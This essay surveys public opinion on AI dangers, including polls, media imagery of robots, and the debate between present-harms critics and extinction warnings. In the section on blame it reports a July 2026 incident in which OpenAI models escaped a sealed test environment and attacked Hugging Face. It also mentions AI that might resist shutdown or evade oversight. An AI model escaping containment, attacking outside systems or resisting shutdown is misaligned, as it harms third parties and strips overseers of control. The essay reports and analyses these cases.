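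Job loss is the danger of AI that people mention most readily. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs. A month earlier, CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults a similar question with no time frame and apparently no "not sure" option. In that poll, 65% expected fewer jobs and 18% expected more. A large majority expected fewer jobs under either wording, but the share expecting more was over three times as high in the CBS poll, which suggests that many of those optimists were guessing.

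Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7". He worries about what the trucks' owners will do about his job, not that the trucks will rebel. The trucks he imagines do exactly what their owners bought them to do, so making AI perfectly obedient would not reassure him.

Other fears are about companies and the state. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government's approach was to let the companies "do whatever they want".

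Chapman University ranks Americans' fears using a national survey that includes dozens of dangers unrelated to AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 survey, "harming the political process" with AI came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. No fear about AI had reached the top ten before. Environmental damage from AI ranked just below high medical bills, which came 18th, and the loss of jobs and personal relationships to AI also made the top 25.

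Marketplace summarized the ranking as showing that Americans fear AI more than climate change. The AI items on politics and the economy did rank above climate change, but those on jobs and relationships ranked below it. AI also appears on the list several times, which gives it more chances to rank high. The ranking does not measure how prominent these fears are in people's minds.

Many people also fear machines with wills of their own. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes an international poll in which many respondents named scenarios where AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

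"Human control" also has an everyday meaning, so those eight in ten do not necessarily all fear something like Skynet. A parent who wants a teacher rather than a program to mark a child's exam is asking for human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found almost no opposition to making schools disclose when AI evaluates their students, and 59% support for strict regulation because of AI's potential risks. Some of those who want human control are probably thinking of a school or an insurance company that lets software make a decision. Even someone who thinks people are unlikely to lose control of AI would probably call that control important.

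The October poll is still useful because it used the same scale for both kinds of danger. About as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as keeping AI under control, and most Democrats and most Republicans supported each. By comparison, about half gave the same priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

### Women and men, young and old

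American women and men now use chatbots at about the same rate (47% and 50%), but women are more pessimistic about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 33% of women expect AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 17% expect it to affect them for the better. Among men, 27% expect a change for the worse and 29% for the better. Women are also more likely to say that AI is advancing too quickly (68%, compared with 58% of men).

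Men and women differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. Women are 12 points less likely than men to expect AI to benefit them personally and 6 points more likely to expect it to harm them, and the pattern is similar for society as a whole. Men also report having heard more about AI, are more likely to say they use it daily, and report getting more done with it. Any of these differences might explain part of their enthusiasm.

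Older people used to be more worried about AI than younger people, but this is no longer true in the United States. The share of adults under 30 who feel more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. People under 30 are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society, at 48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University also found that American attitudes had become less favorable, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

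This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI comes from unfamiliarity, because young adults use chatbots the most. They will also spend the next 20 years in the labour market. People over 65, most of whom will not be working, are the least likely to foresee job losses (63%).

The older pattern still held elsewhere in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that older people, women, people with less education and people who go online less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Education is only a rough stand-in for income, but if the two go together, poorer people within a country tend to be more worried. People in poorer countries, however, tend to be less worried than people in richer ones.

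### The "Worried West"

Gallup is partnering with Microsoft, a large seller of AI products, to include questions on AI in its 2026 World Poll, which will eventually reach about 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that asking about AI across countries is difficult because many people in some countries have heard of AI without using it. Questions that seem obvious in one place may confuse people in another.

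The first results cover 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 countries, a majority of those who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. The figures on daily life cover only adults who knew that AI tools existed, who made up 81% of adults in the median country.

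The three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Rich Western countries with many daily users of AI also tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry (*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

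A country where more people use AI can also be more worried about it, even though Gallup found that people who use AI more often generally worry less. A pattern among individuals need not hold between countries. Suppose that in a richer country, 60% of people use AI daily, and 40% of those users are worried, compared with 60% of everyone else. In a poorer country, only 30% use it daily, and 20% of them are worried, compared with 35% of everyone else. In both of these invented countries, users worry less than non-users. Yet the richer country has twice the share of users and more worry overall, at 48% against about 31%. This could happen if something made everyone in the richer country more anxious, whether or not they use AI, such as fear for office jobs, distrust of technology companies or the tone of the news.

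Diego-Rosell's claim that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon" is too strong, because Egypt and Palestine are on Gallup's own short list of countries where negative feelings outweigh positive ones. He suggested that people there may already be anxious and that this affects their answers, which is reasonable, but the same could be said of Americans. He also had not seen results for Germany or France.

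Other surveys contain more counterexamples. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), which uses interviews from 2024 in 29 countries, the Philippines had the highest concern about lost jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. This also complicates the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), a review of several international polls, that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic. In the 2024 interviews, Japan and South Korea, both rich, were comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. In Pew Research Center's 2025 data, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, compared with about half of Americans and Italians.

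About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned in that survey too. But in the poll that GZERO Media describes, Brazil was among the countries where the most people expected AI to improve society, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India. The two results are compatible, because someone can expect their country to gain from AI and still be uneasy about living through the change.

The same distinction helps reconcile two headlines from September 2026 that seemed to contradict each other. A few days before Gallup announced that optimism was widespread, Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, presented a gloomier Pew study, also of 37 countries. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June. Gallup had asked about feelings and effects on daily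 life, while Lippert's headline came from a question about jobs. People may enjoy using AI and expect it to make their own days easier, but still think it will leave fewer jobs.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* has the clearest evidence of such mixed feelings. Across 47 countries, 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. The single scale in the 2019 British survey would not have shown this overlap. Worry was the dominant emotion in many advanced economies, and optimism was dominant in the emerging ones. Trust in AI systems was also lower in the advanced economies (39%) than in the emerging ones (57%).

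National averages also make countries look more uniform than they are. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the rest was between individuals in the same country. Knowing that someone is Filipino or Japanese therefore does little to predict how they feel about AI. A message written for "the worried West" would reach many Westerners who are not worried and miss many worried people elsewhere.

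### Using AI every day and fearing it

Many people both use AI and fear it. Among Americans who use AI every day, 48% told Rutgers that they were worried about it, compared with 50% of all Americans. Anger about AI rose as use spread, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. However, surveys by Chapman and Gallup found that heavy users worry less, so the relationship between use and worry varies from one survey to another.

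The benefits people report from AI are mostly to themselves, while the damage they expect is mostly to society. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Someone can be glad of help with a difficult email and still think a country will be worse off if nobody writes their own emails.

Refusing to use AI also does little to prevent the harms people have in mind. Among employed Americans, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. Suppose one of them, an accounts clerk, thinks AI will eventually eliminate half the jobs in her office. Boycotting AI would not stop that, and she might be among the first to lose her job if her colleagues work faster with AI than she does without it. Her daily use reflects her position at work, so it is weak evidence of whether she approves of the technology.

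Some people use AI without really choosing to. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, though many of them were presumably looking for a web page.

These surveys can't show whether experience with AI reduces fear of it. Diego-Rosell said of Gallup's results that using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Pew asked Americans who do not use chatbots why not, 54% said concern about their personal information was a major reason, and 45% said distrust of the answers was. If worried people avoid chatbots, users will look calmer than non-users even if using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after they started using AI.

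## The view that frightening stories mislead the public

Many scholars who study stories about AI think the public is often afraid of the wrong thing. They argue that films and news pictures show a technology that does not exist, and that people who fear it overlook dangers from the AI software already around them.

The Royal Society set out this view at length in December 2018, after the workshops it ran with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, had reached a similar conclusion that April. Cave and Dihal helped write the Royal Society's report, and Dihal later co-wrote a guide to better pictures of AI. Much of the case therefore comes from a small, overlapping group, whose agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

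They also object to exaggerated hopes. Developers who promise too much can help create a hype bubble, and the public may stop trusting the whole field when it bursts.

### From a humanlike picture to the wrong rules

The argument about fear has four steps:

1. Films, novels and news pictures show AI as a humanlike body with a will of its own.
2. People who know little about the technology use that picture to work out what AI might do.
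3. They therefore worry about killer robots, and overlook biased software, the people who build it and the uses they put it to.
4. As a result, they reject useful systems or demand the wrong rules.

The Royal Society gives several reasons why storytellers keep choosing humanlike machines. People consider themselves the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own shape. The machines in stories usually do human work, and films need parts for actors. Studios also like to repeat what has already sold.

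Picturing AI as a body with a face suggests that it has wishes, which might conflict with ours, but doesn't draw attention to its training data or the company that sold it. Suppose a hospital buys software that picks out scans for urgent review. A patient who imagines a robot doctor may refuse to let the software examine her scan, and so get her diagnosis later. She is also less likely to ask whether the developers tested the software on people like her, or who is responsible if it misses a tumour. If enough voters think as she does, the government may legislate against machines with wills of their own without regulating how hospital software is tested.

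According to the Royal Society, politicians may respond to a misleading story because it resonates with voters or because they believe it themselves. Meanwhile, problems such as bias, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure get less attention because they are harder to turn into a gripping story.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) explains how a story can also hide the people responsible. Its example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that humanity has "just encountered an alien intelligence" that might destroy civilisation. If people encountered AI rather than made it, they can hardly be expected to understand it, and nobody is to blame for what it does. The study contrasts this with the view of the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that AI "is not inevitable" and its harms are preventable. The criticism is fair about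 responsibility, but people can build something and still fail to understand or control it, so Harari's fear could be justified even though the word "alien" is misleading.

Researchers can test the first three steps by counting robots in films and newspapers, measuring whether seeing them changes what people believe, and checking whether people who worry about robots pay less attention to bias. The last step is only partly empirical. A study could show that frightened people turn down useful systems, but calling a rule wrong requires a judgement about which dangers are real. The argument also assumes that the frightening picture is false, which no study of public opinion can establish.

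The Royal Society had little evidence for the middle of this argument in 2018, and its report called for more research on media coverage and the influence of fiction. Many of the descriptions that Cave and colleagues collected the following year mentioned robots, which fits the claim that people reason from the picture. But the American polls of 2026 found plenty of worry about jobs, privacy and politics, so people were evidently not thinking only of robots.

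### What the House of Lords committee concluded

The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* described many hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed a world without work and the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, but it judged the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also thought popular culture was "light-years away" from the reality, and that a non-specialist could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions".

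Many of the researchers and developers who gave evidence to the committee blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting for an unduly negative view of AI. Some said that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. Other witnesses blamed the researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists often exaggerated AI's potential to win grants, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why researchers were not working with the media to get better stories published.

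Some witnesses feared that AI would meet the kind of hostility genetically modified crops did in the 1990s and 2000s. The committee's account of that episode doesn't fit the argument about misleading pictures very well. The committee recalls that companies struggled to explain how the crops would benefit individual consumers, and that people came to see large corporations as the main beneficiaries. People objected to who would profit, and a more accurate picture of the technology might not have removed that objection.

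Witnesses also disagreed about the purpose of talking to the public. Some wanted to build trust in AI to prevent a backlash. Others replied that some uses of AI would not deserve trust. The committee concluded that the government should explain the risks of AI, and should neither intervene in how journalists report on it nor promote an entirely positive view of it.

The Royal Society likewise calls controlling public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable". However, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the announcement of its report, calls for more diverse portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Confidence is a different aim from accuracy, and anyone who corrects false pictures for the sake of accuracy has to accept that the truth may leave people less confident.

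### The stories that experts found missing

In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. Sixteen of the scholars did not identify as male. The researchers asked which stories were common, how far these differed from reality, who appeared in them, who told them, and which stories were missing.

Participants named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They thought stories alternated between disaster and miracle cures, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies. Several noticed that the people who design and operate the machines hardly ever appear in the stories.

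Participants most missed stories about ordinary life. One said that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, which storytellers seldom depict. Another said, "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories". Over half wanted more stories about art and creativity, such as musicians who compose with AI. Others suggested stories about AI tutors, care for elderly people and plant-based food.

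Some of the missing stories were about harm. One social scientist pointed out that many people might accept facial recognition in principle, but in practice it could bring more police attention to the communities that officers already stop and search most. Another participant asked who counts as "we" when developers ask what we want from AI. For example, one person with very poor eyesight was eager for driverless cars, but their partner hated the idea.

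The participants wanted storytellers to work with the people AI affects, including those who have no say in its development. One liked the idea of young people using forecasting tools to think rigorously about different futures. Chubb and colleagues add that audiences should ask who is telling a story, what genre it belongs to and what it is for.

These interviews are good evidence of what a group of scholars wanted, but they do not measure which stories the public hears. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their questions encouraged participants to treat the dominant stories as already known. The wish list also mixes accuracy with optimism. Over a quarter of participants thought that AI would create jobs rather than replace them, a forecast that could be wrong. A true story about a composer who enjoys using AI can also mislead audiences if they hear only stories like it.

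A frightening story can be partly accurate. HAL ranked its mission above the lives of the crew, which one scientist called "an error of specification from a software standpoint", and engineers could make that kind of mistake with a real system. HAL also shows that audiences can find an AI frightening without a humanlike body.

### How often news pictures show robots

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, a study by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues in the *Journal of Science Communication*, examined how common robot pictures were in German news about AI. It covered 818 images from 589 articles in six national newspapers and magazines. The articles came from 2019 and from the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and all mentioned AI in the headline or subtitle. Coders recorded the objects in each image, and one image could contain several.

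| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects recorded | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Computers, as a share of objects | 9% | 13% |

People were by far the most common objects in both periods. The robot figures are shares of objects, so the share of images with a robot was somewhat higher. The 67 robots in the later period appeared in at most 10% of images, compared with at most about 23% in 2019. Only 8% of the later articles about generative AI, which produces text or pictures, showed a robot.

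These results count against the claim that robots dominate AI news, at least in these titles. But most of the people in the pictures were the subjects of the articles, such as scientists and managers, and critics are mainly concerned with how editors depict AI itself. Objects meant to represent AI directly made up 37% of the total in 2019 and 23% later. If all the robots belong to that group, they account for about 43% of it in 2019 and 30% later. In the later period, 97% of the robots were humanlike. So editors who tried to show AI itself still chose a humanlike robot fairly often.

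Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also found few mismatches between pictures and text, though they judged the matches somewhat leniently. For example, they consider robots largely suitable for articles about reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results, because engineers use it in robotics. But developers also use it to train chatbots, which have no bodies.

The six titles are all serious publications. The researchers left out tabloids after finding few illustrated articles about AI in them, and they warn against applying the results to other media or countries. The earlier studies they review have conflicting findings. An automated analysis of articles from the website AI Topics found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Another study found people in 72% of the *New York Times* images it examined and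 85% of those in *China Daily*.

The evidence from headlines is also mixed. *An Alien in the Newsroom* scored 1,682 headlines published by ten European and US newspapers in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Its "AI anxiety index" drew on features associated with misconceptions and clickbait, such as language that treats AI as humanlike. The average score rose by about 11% after the launch, with a 61% rise in regional newspapers and a 7% fall in national ones. The index measures how headlines are written, so the rise does not show that readers became more anxious or that the headlines were wrong.

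### Better pictures, and the race and sex of robots

Better Images of AI (2023) is a non-profit collaboration that researches and creates alternatives to the usual pictures of AI. It argues that images of robots and other science-fiction imagery set unrealistic expectations, may spread fear, and hide the people accountable for AI. The British organisation We and AI manages the project, according to *Better Images of AI*, a guide by Dihal and Duarte (2023) for people who use or make pictures of AI.

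The guide advises against images such as white robots, descending code and computerised brains. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?*, which recommends the guide to researchers, warns that clichés can make AI seem magical or beyond human control. The design researcher Maggie Mustaklem has compared putting a robot above a story about a language model to putting a pear above an article about apples. Reuters Institute's interview with her, *What’s wrong with the robots?*, uses an alternative image, a collage of mirrors reflecting a variety of people, which represents the human origin of the data behind AI.

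Universities and researchers, like journalists, contribute to the problem. LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022) points to the humanoid robots that universities display at open days and to the marketing pictures on researchers' blogs.

Another criticism is that robot pictures give AI a race and a sex. The Royal Society says that stock images tend to show "a white plastic man" with Caucasian features, and connects this with a long history of racist ideas that link whiteness to intellect. Film robots are often muscular, aggressive men or conventionally beautiful women. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the maker of a female robot chooses a man who is not an expert to judge whether she has humanlike intelligence, because he will find her attractive. The Royal Society suggests that the fear of a superior AI might reflect colonial history, in which people claimed greater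 intelligence to justify ruling others.

That last suggestion might explain why the fear is so gripping, but it is irrelevant to whether an AI could take control. The complaint about stereotypes doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Editors who expect a catastrophe have as much reason as anyone to avoid implying that intelligence is white or that female machines exist to please men.

Tania Duarte, who co-wrote the guide, said in Capacity's *AI's image problem* that some larger outlets now choose their pictures much more carefully, but that the growing number of small content creators is making the problem worse. Image generators can repeat the same clichés. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports an early test in which over 90% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made for prompts about AI added to the hype.

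But replacing the robot does not make a picture neutral. The mirrors draw attention to human data and show little of what the system can do. A screenshot of a chatbot is accurate, but it could make a risky system look like any other office program. Experiments would be needed to find out whether either picture would change anyone's opinion.

### Who decides what is distorted?

A critic who calls a fear distorted needs an accurate account of what AI can do and may soon be able to do. Experts disagree about this, and Cave and colleagues accept that whether their eight stories count as distortions depends on one's standpoint.

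The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) made this objection the day after the Lords committee published its report. It cited a survey in which AI experts gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. It accepted that most experts expected the result to be good, but called the committee short-sighted for excluding such machines from the "real opportunities and risks".

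Some of what the critics dismissed has since appeared. The experts in that survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in 2022. The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee said the public unrealistically pictured AI as a humanoid robot or a highly intelligent "disembodied voice" that could help with a range of tasks. Many people now have such a voice on their phones. In 2020 a scientist told Chubb and colleagues that AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks, and that the idea that they could substitute for humans was "Absolute nonsense!" A single chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and discuss a photograph.

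These examples show that critics were too confident about which abilities belonged to fiction. They do not show that a superintelligent machine would turn on people, and no robot with murderous intentions has yet appeared. Any advice that relied on the Royal Society's judgement that many of the issues in these stories were "decades if not centuries away" needs checking again. The Society has archived the project's web page, *AI narratives*, with a notice that it may not represent the latest thinking.

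Members of the House of Lords have not settled the matter either. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, another Lords committee in 2024 still considered the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated and thought near-term dangers such as cyber attacks more important. But a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warning about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Later that month, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Hunt asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligent AI*, Clement-Jones (2026), who had chaired the 2018 committee, called the debate "extremely profound and thoughtful". Politicians' interest makes it harder to treat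 the subject as something only film fans worry about, though it does not show that the danger is real.

The critics can fairly reply that much of their case does not depend on any forecast. A chatbot has no body, however capable it becomes. A picture of a robot makes it easier to forget that people at a bank chose to use the software that wrongly rejected a loan application. Biased software can also do harm now, whatever happens later. Experts who disagree about extinction can still agree that a metal skeleton is an inaccurate picture of a language model.

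This reply keeps the criticism of the pictures but drops the claim that the fear itself is mistaken. The argument that a system might resist being switched off does not assume that it has a body or feels hatred. Replacing the Terminator with a photograph of a data centre would give readers a better idea of what AI looks like, but they would still need to know what the software can do and how well its developers can control it.

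## Two views that warnings of extinction are exaggerated

Two groups of critics, with different aims, say that the fear of extinction is mistaken. Present-harms critics, mostly academics and science writers, say that talk of extinction hides the damage AI does now and flatters the companies that make it. AI optimists, who include investors, engineers and President Donald Trump, say that such talk could deprive people of AI's benefits and cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

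### The premise both camps share

Both camps need to show only that nobody has a good reason to expect extinction, not that it is impossible. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligent machine. He thinks nobody knows how to make one, or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough.

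Newport also rejects the companies' usual answer, which is that their models will write better versions of themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This disagreement matters because if AI can do the research, it is less reassuring that people don't yet know how to build a superintelligence.

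A contributor to UnHerd (2026) gave a simpler reason for doubt, that people have already survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. But any species that can look back on its catastrophes must have survived them, so the record would look the same even if the danger had been high. AI might also be able to plan, unlike plagues and ice ages.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The figure seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air", and he complains that no journalist seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at it.

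In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) had already answered this kind of objection. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a limit at least as strict as the accident rate of commercial flights, which is roughly 1 in 10 million, based on about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year.

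This sets a high standard for anyone who wants to dismiss the risk, but it only identifies which dangers deserve investigation. It is also open to abuse, because anyone can invent a catastrophe large enough to outweigh every doubt, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works only if the estimates are meaningful. Ball doubts that they are, so the people who give them should still explain their reasons to the public.

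### Warnings as advertising

The best-known statement of the present-harms case is *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023. The editors argued that doomsday talk presents AI as an all-powerful machine, which encourages countries to compete for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also argued that such talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They wanted governments to consult researchers who study the harms of AI and representatives of the communities most at risk from it.

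The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further two months later, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They said the real threat was harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. They wanted regulators to use research on such harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks".

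Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, *The AI Con*, also deals with hopeful exaggeration. The journalist Morgan Sung explained on a podcast that it describes "boosters", who expect AI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to bring collapse or extinction. Bender and Hanna think the two groups feed the same hype, because both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, traces that hype back to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The mathematician John McCarthy named the workshop's subject "artificial intelligence", partly, Bender and Hanna say, to keep out Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

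On this account, a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily capable. A law firm that wants software to read contracts may conclude that anything so dangerous must be good at that too, and an investor may conclude that the company will dominate its market. Bender told the BBC that the industry's warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

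Warnings may also help the largest companies shape the rules. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. Governments that believe this will ask those leaders what the law should be. Suppose the resulting law makes every developer spend $10 million on safety tests. That is 0.1% of a large company's annual revenue of $10 billion, but twice a start-up's annual revenue of $5 million. The large company could sincerely support the law and still gain from it.

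All this is a good reason to check what companies say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A locksmith who warns about burglars profits from the fear, but there may still be burglars. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, called the warnings of September 2026 "an op" to bring about regulation, but still said that people should take the concerns seriously. Ball thinks that both Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic began that month's alarm, spoke in good faith.

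The commercial motive is also a poor fit for many of the people giving these warnings. Coxon gave up his job and wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). Six days later, a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics to take the risk seriously, is a professor at Berkeley.

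Former employees aren't necessarily impartial, since they may keep their shares, friends and beliefs after leaving a company. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose machines are beyond ordinary comprehension, and now seems to believe it. That may explain how an honest insider could be wrong, but critics would still have to show that the insider is wrong, for example by finding the faulty step in the argument that a capable system might resist being switched off.

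If the warnings of September 2026 were advertising, some of their effects were unwelcome. Shares slipped on the following Monday because investors thought companies might build AI more slowly, ABC News reported. Politicians who want to stop the companies' work could also use the warnings to support their case. Five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the most advanced development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). After the insiders spoke, Sanders told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that only a "moron" would not listen to them, Ball reported. Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, had mocked Sanders the previous December for falling for "Doomer Gloom". Still,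 a fall in chipmakers' shares doesn't rule out a gain for Anthropic's reputation, and testing the advertising theory properly would require evidence about what customers and investors did after hearing a warning.

Another objection is that AI companies don't act as if they believe the warnings. In May 2023 many AI scientists and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. An executive could answer that a less careful rival would take over. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. This excuse is convenient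 and doesn't justify carrying on, but it does mean that someone can sincerely believe in the danger and keep building.

### Who takes the blame

Present-harms critics also say that frightening stories shift responsibility from companies to machines. Their main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test meant to be sealed off from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts code and data. Many news reports said the AI had "gone rogue".

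Ball relays a different account from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She says OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball also discusses an independent report, commissioned by OpenAI, that describes the AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" working on "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that nobody had described the corporations that way, as investigators with norms and ethics of their own. Ahmed (2026) had asked that August, in *‘Going rogue’*, whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people.

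Mitchell is right that OpenAI was at fault, but that doesn't make the system harmless, just as a tiger is still dangerous when the zoo is to blame for leaving its gate open. The point about attention also supports people who fear losing control of AI, because they worry about a system doing damage while the humans in charge aren't watching. A more capable model might need only a smaller mistake to do damage, and future engineers will make mistakes too.

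### Present harms and a shared remedy

According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told the *Guardian* in September 2026 that *Terminator* scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. She had been making this argument for years with her colleague Brent Mittelstadt. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote that people should notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. The science policy expert Jack Stilgoe has also called existential warnings a convenient smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends them as one.

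The distraction hypothesis claims that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Experiments can test whether this is true of the public. Even if ordinary readers can worry about both, it could still be true of institutions, because a parliament has limited time for debate. The lawyer Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, says that American legislators have focused on extreme cases and neglected duller questions, such as how courts should treat AI evidence and how schools should teach writing.

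The main reply is that the same measures can often deal with both kinds of danger. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law might require independent testers to examine a hiring system before its developer sells it. During the same visit, the testers could look for bias against older applicants and for attempts to hide information from the system's supervisors. Price adds that decisions made now may limit what governments can do later, which is another reason to plan for both.

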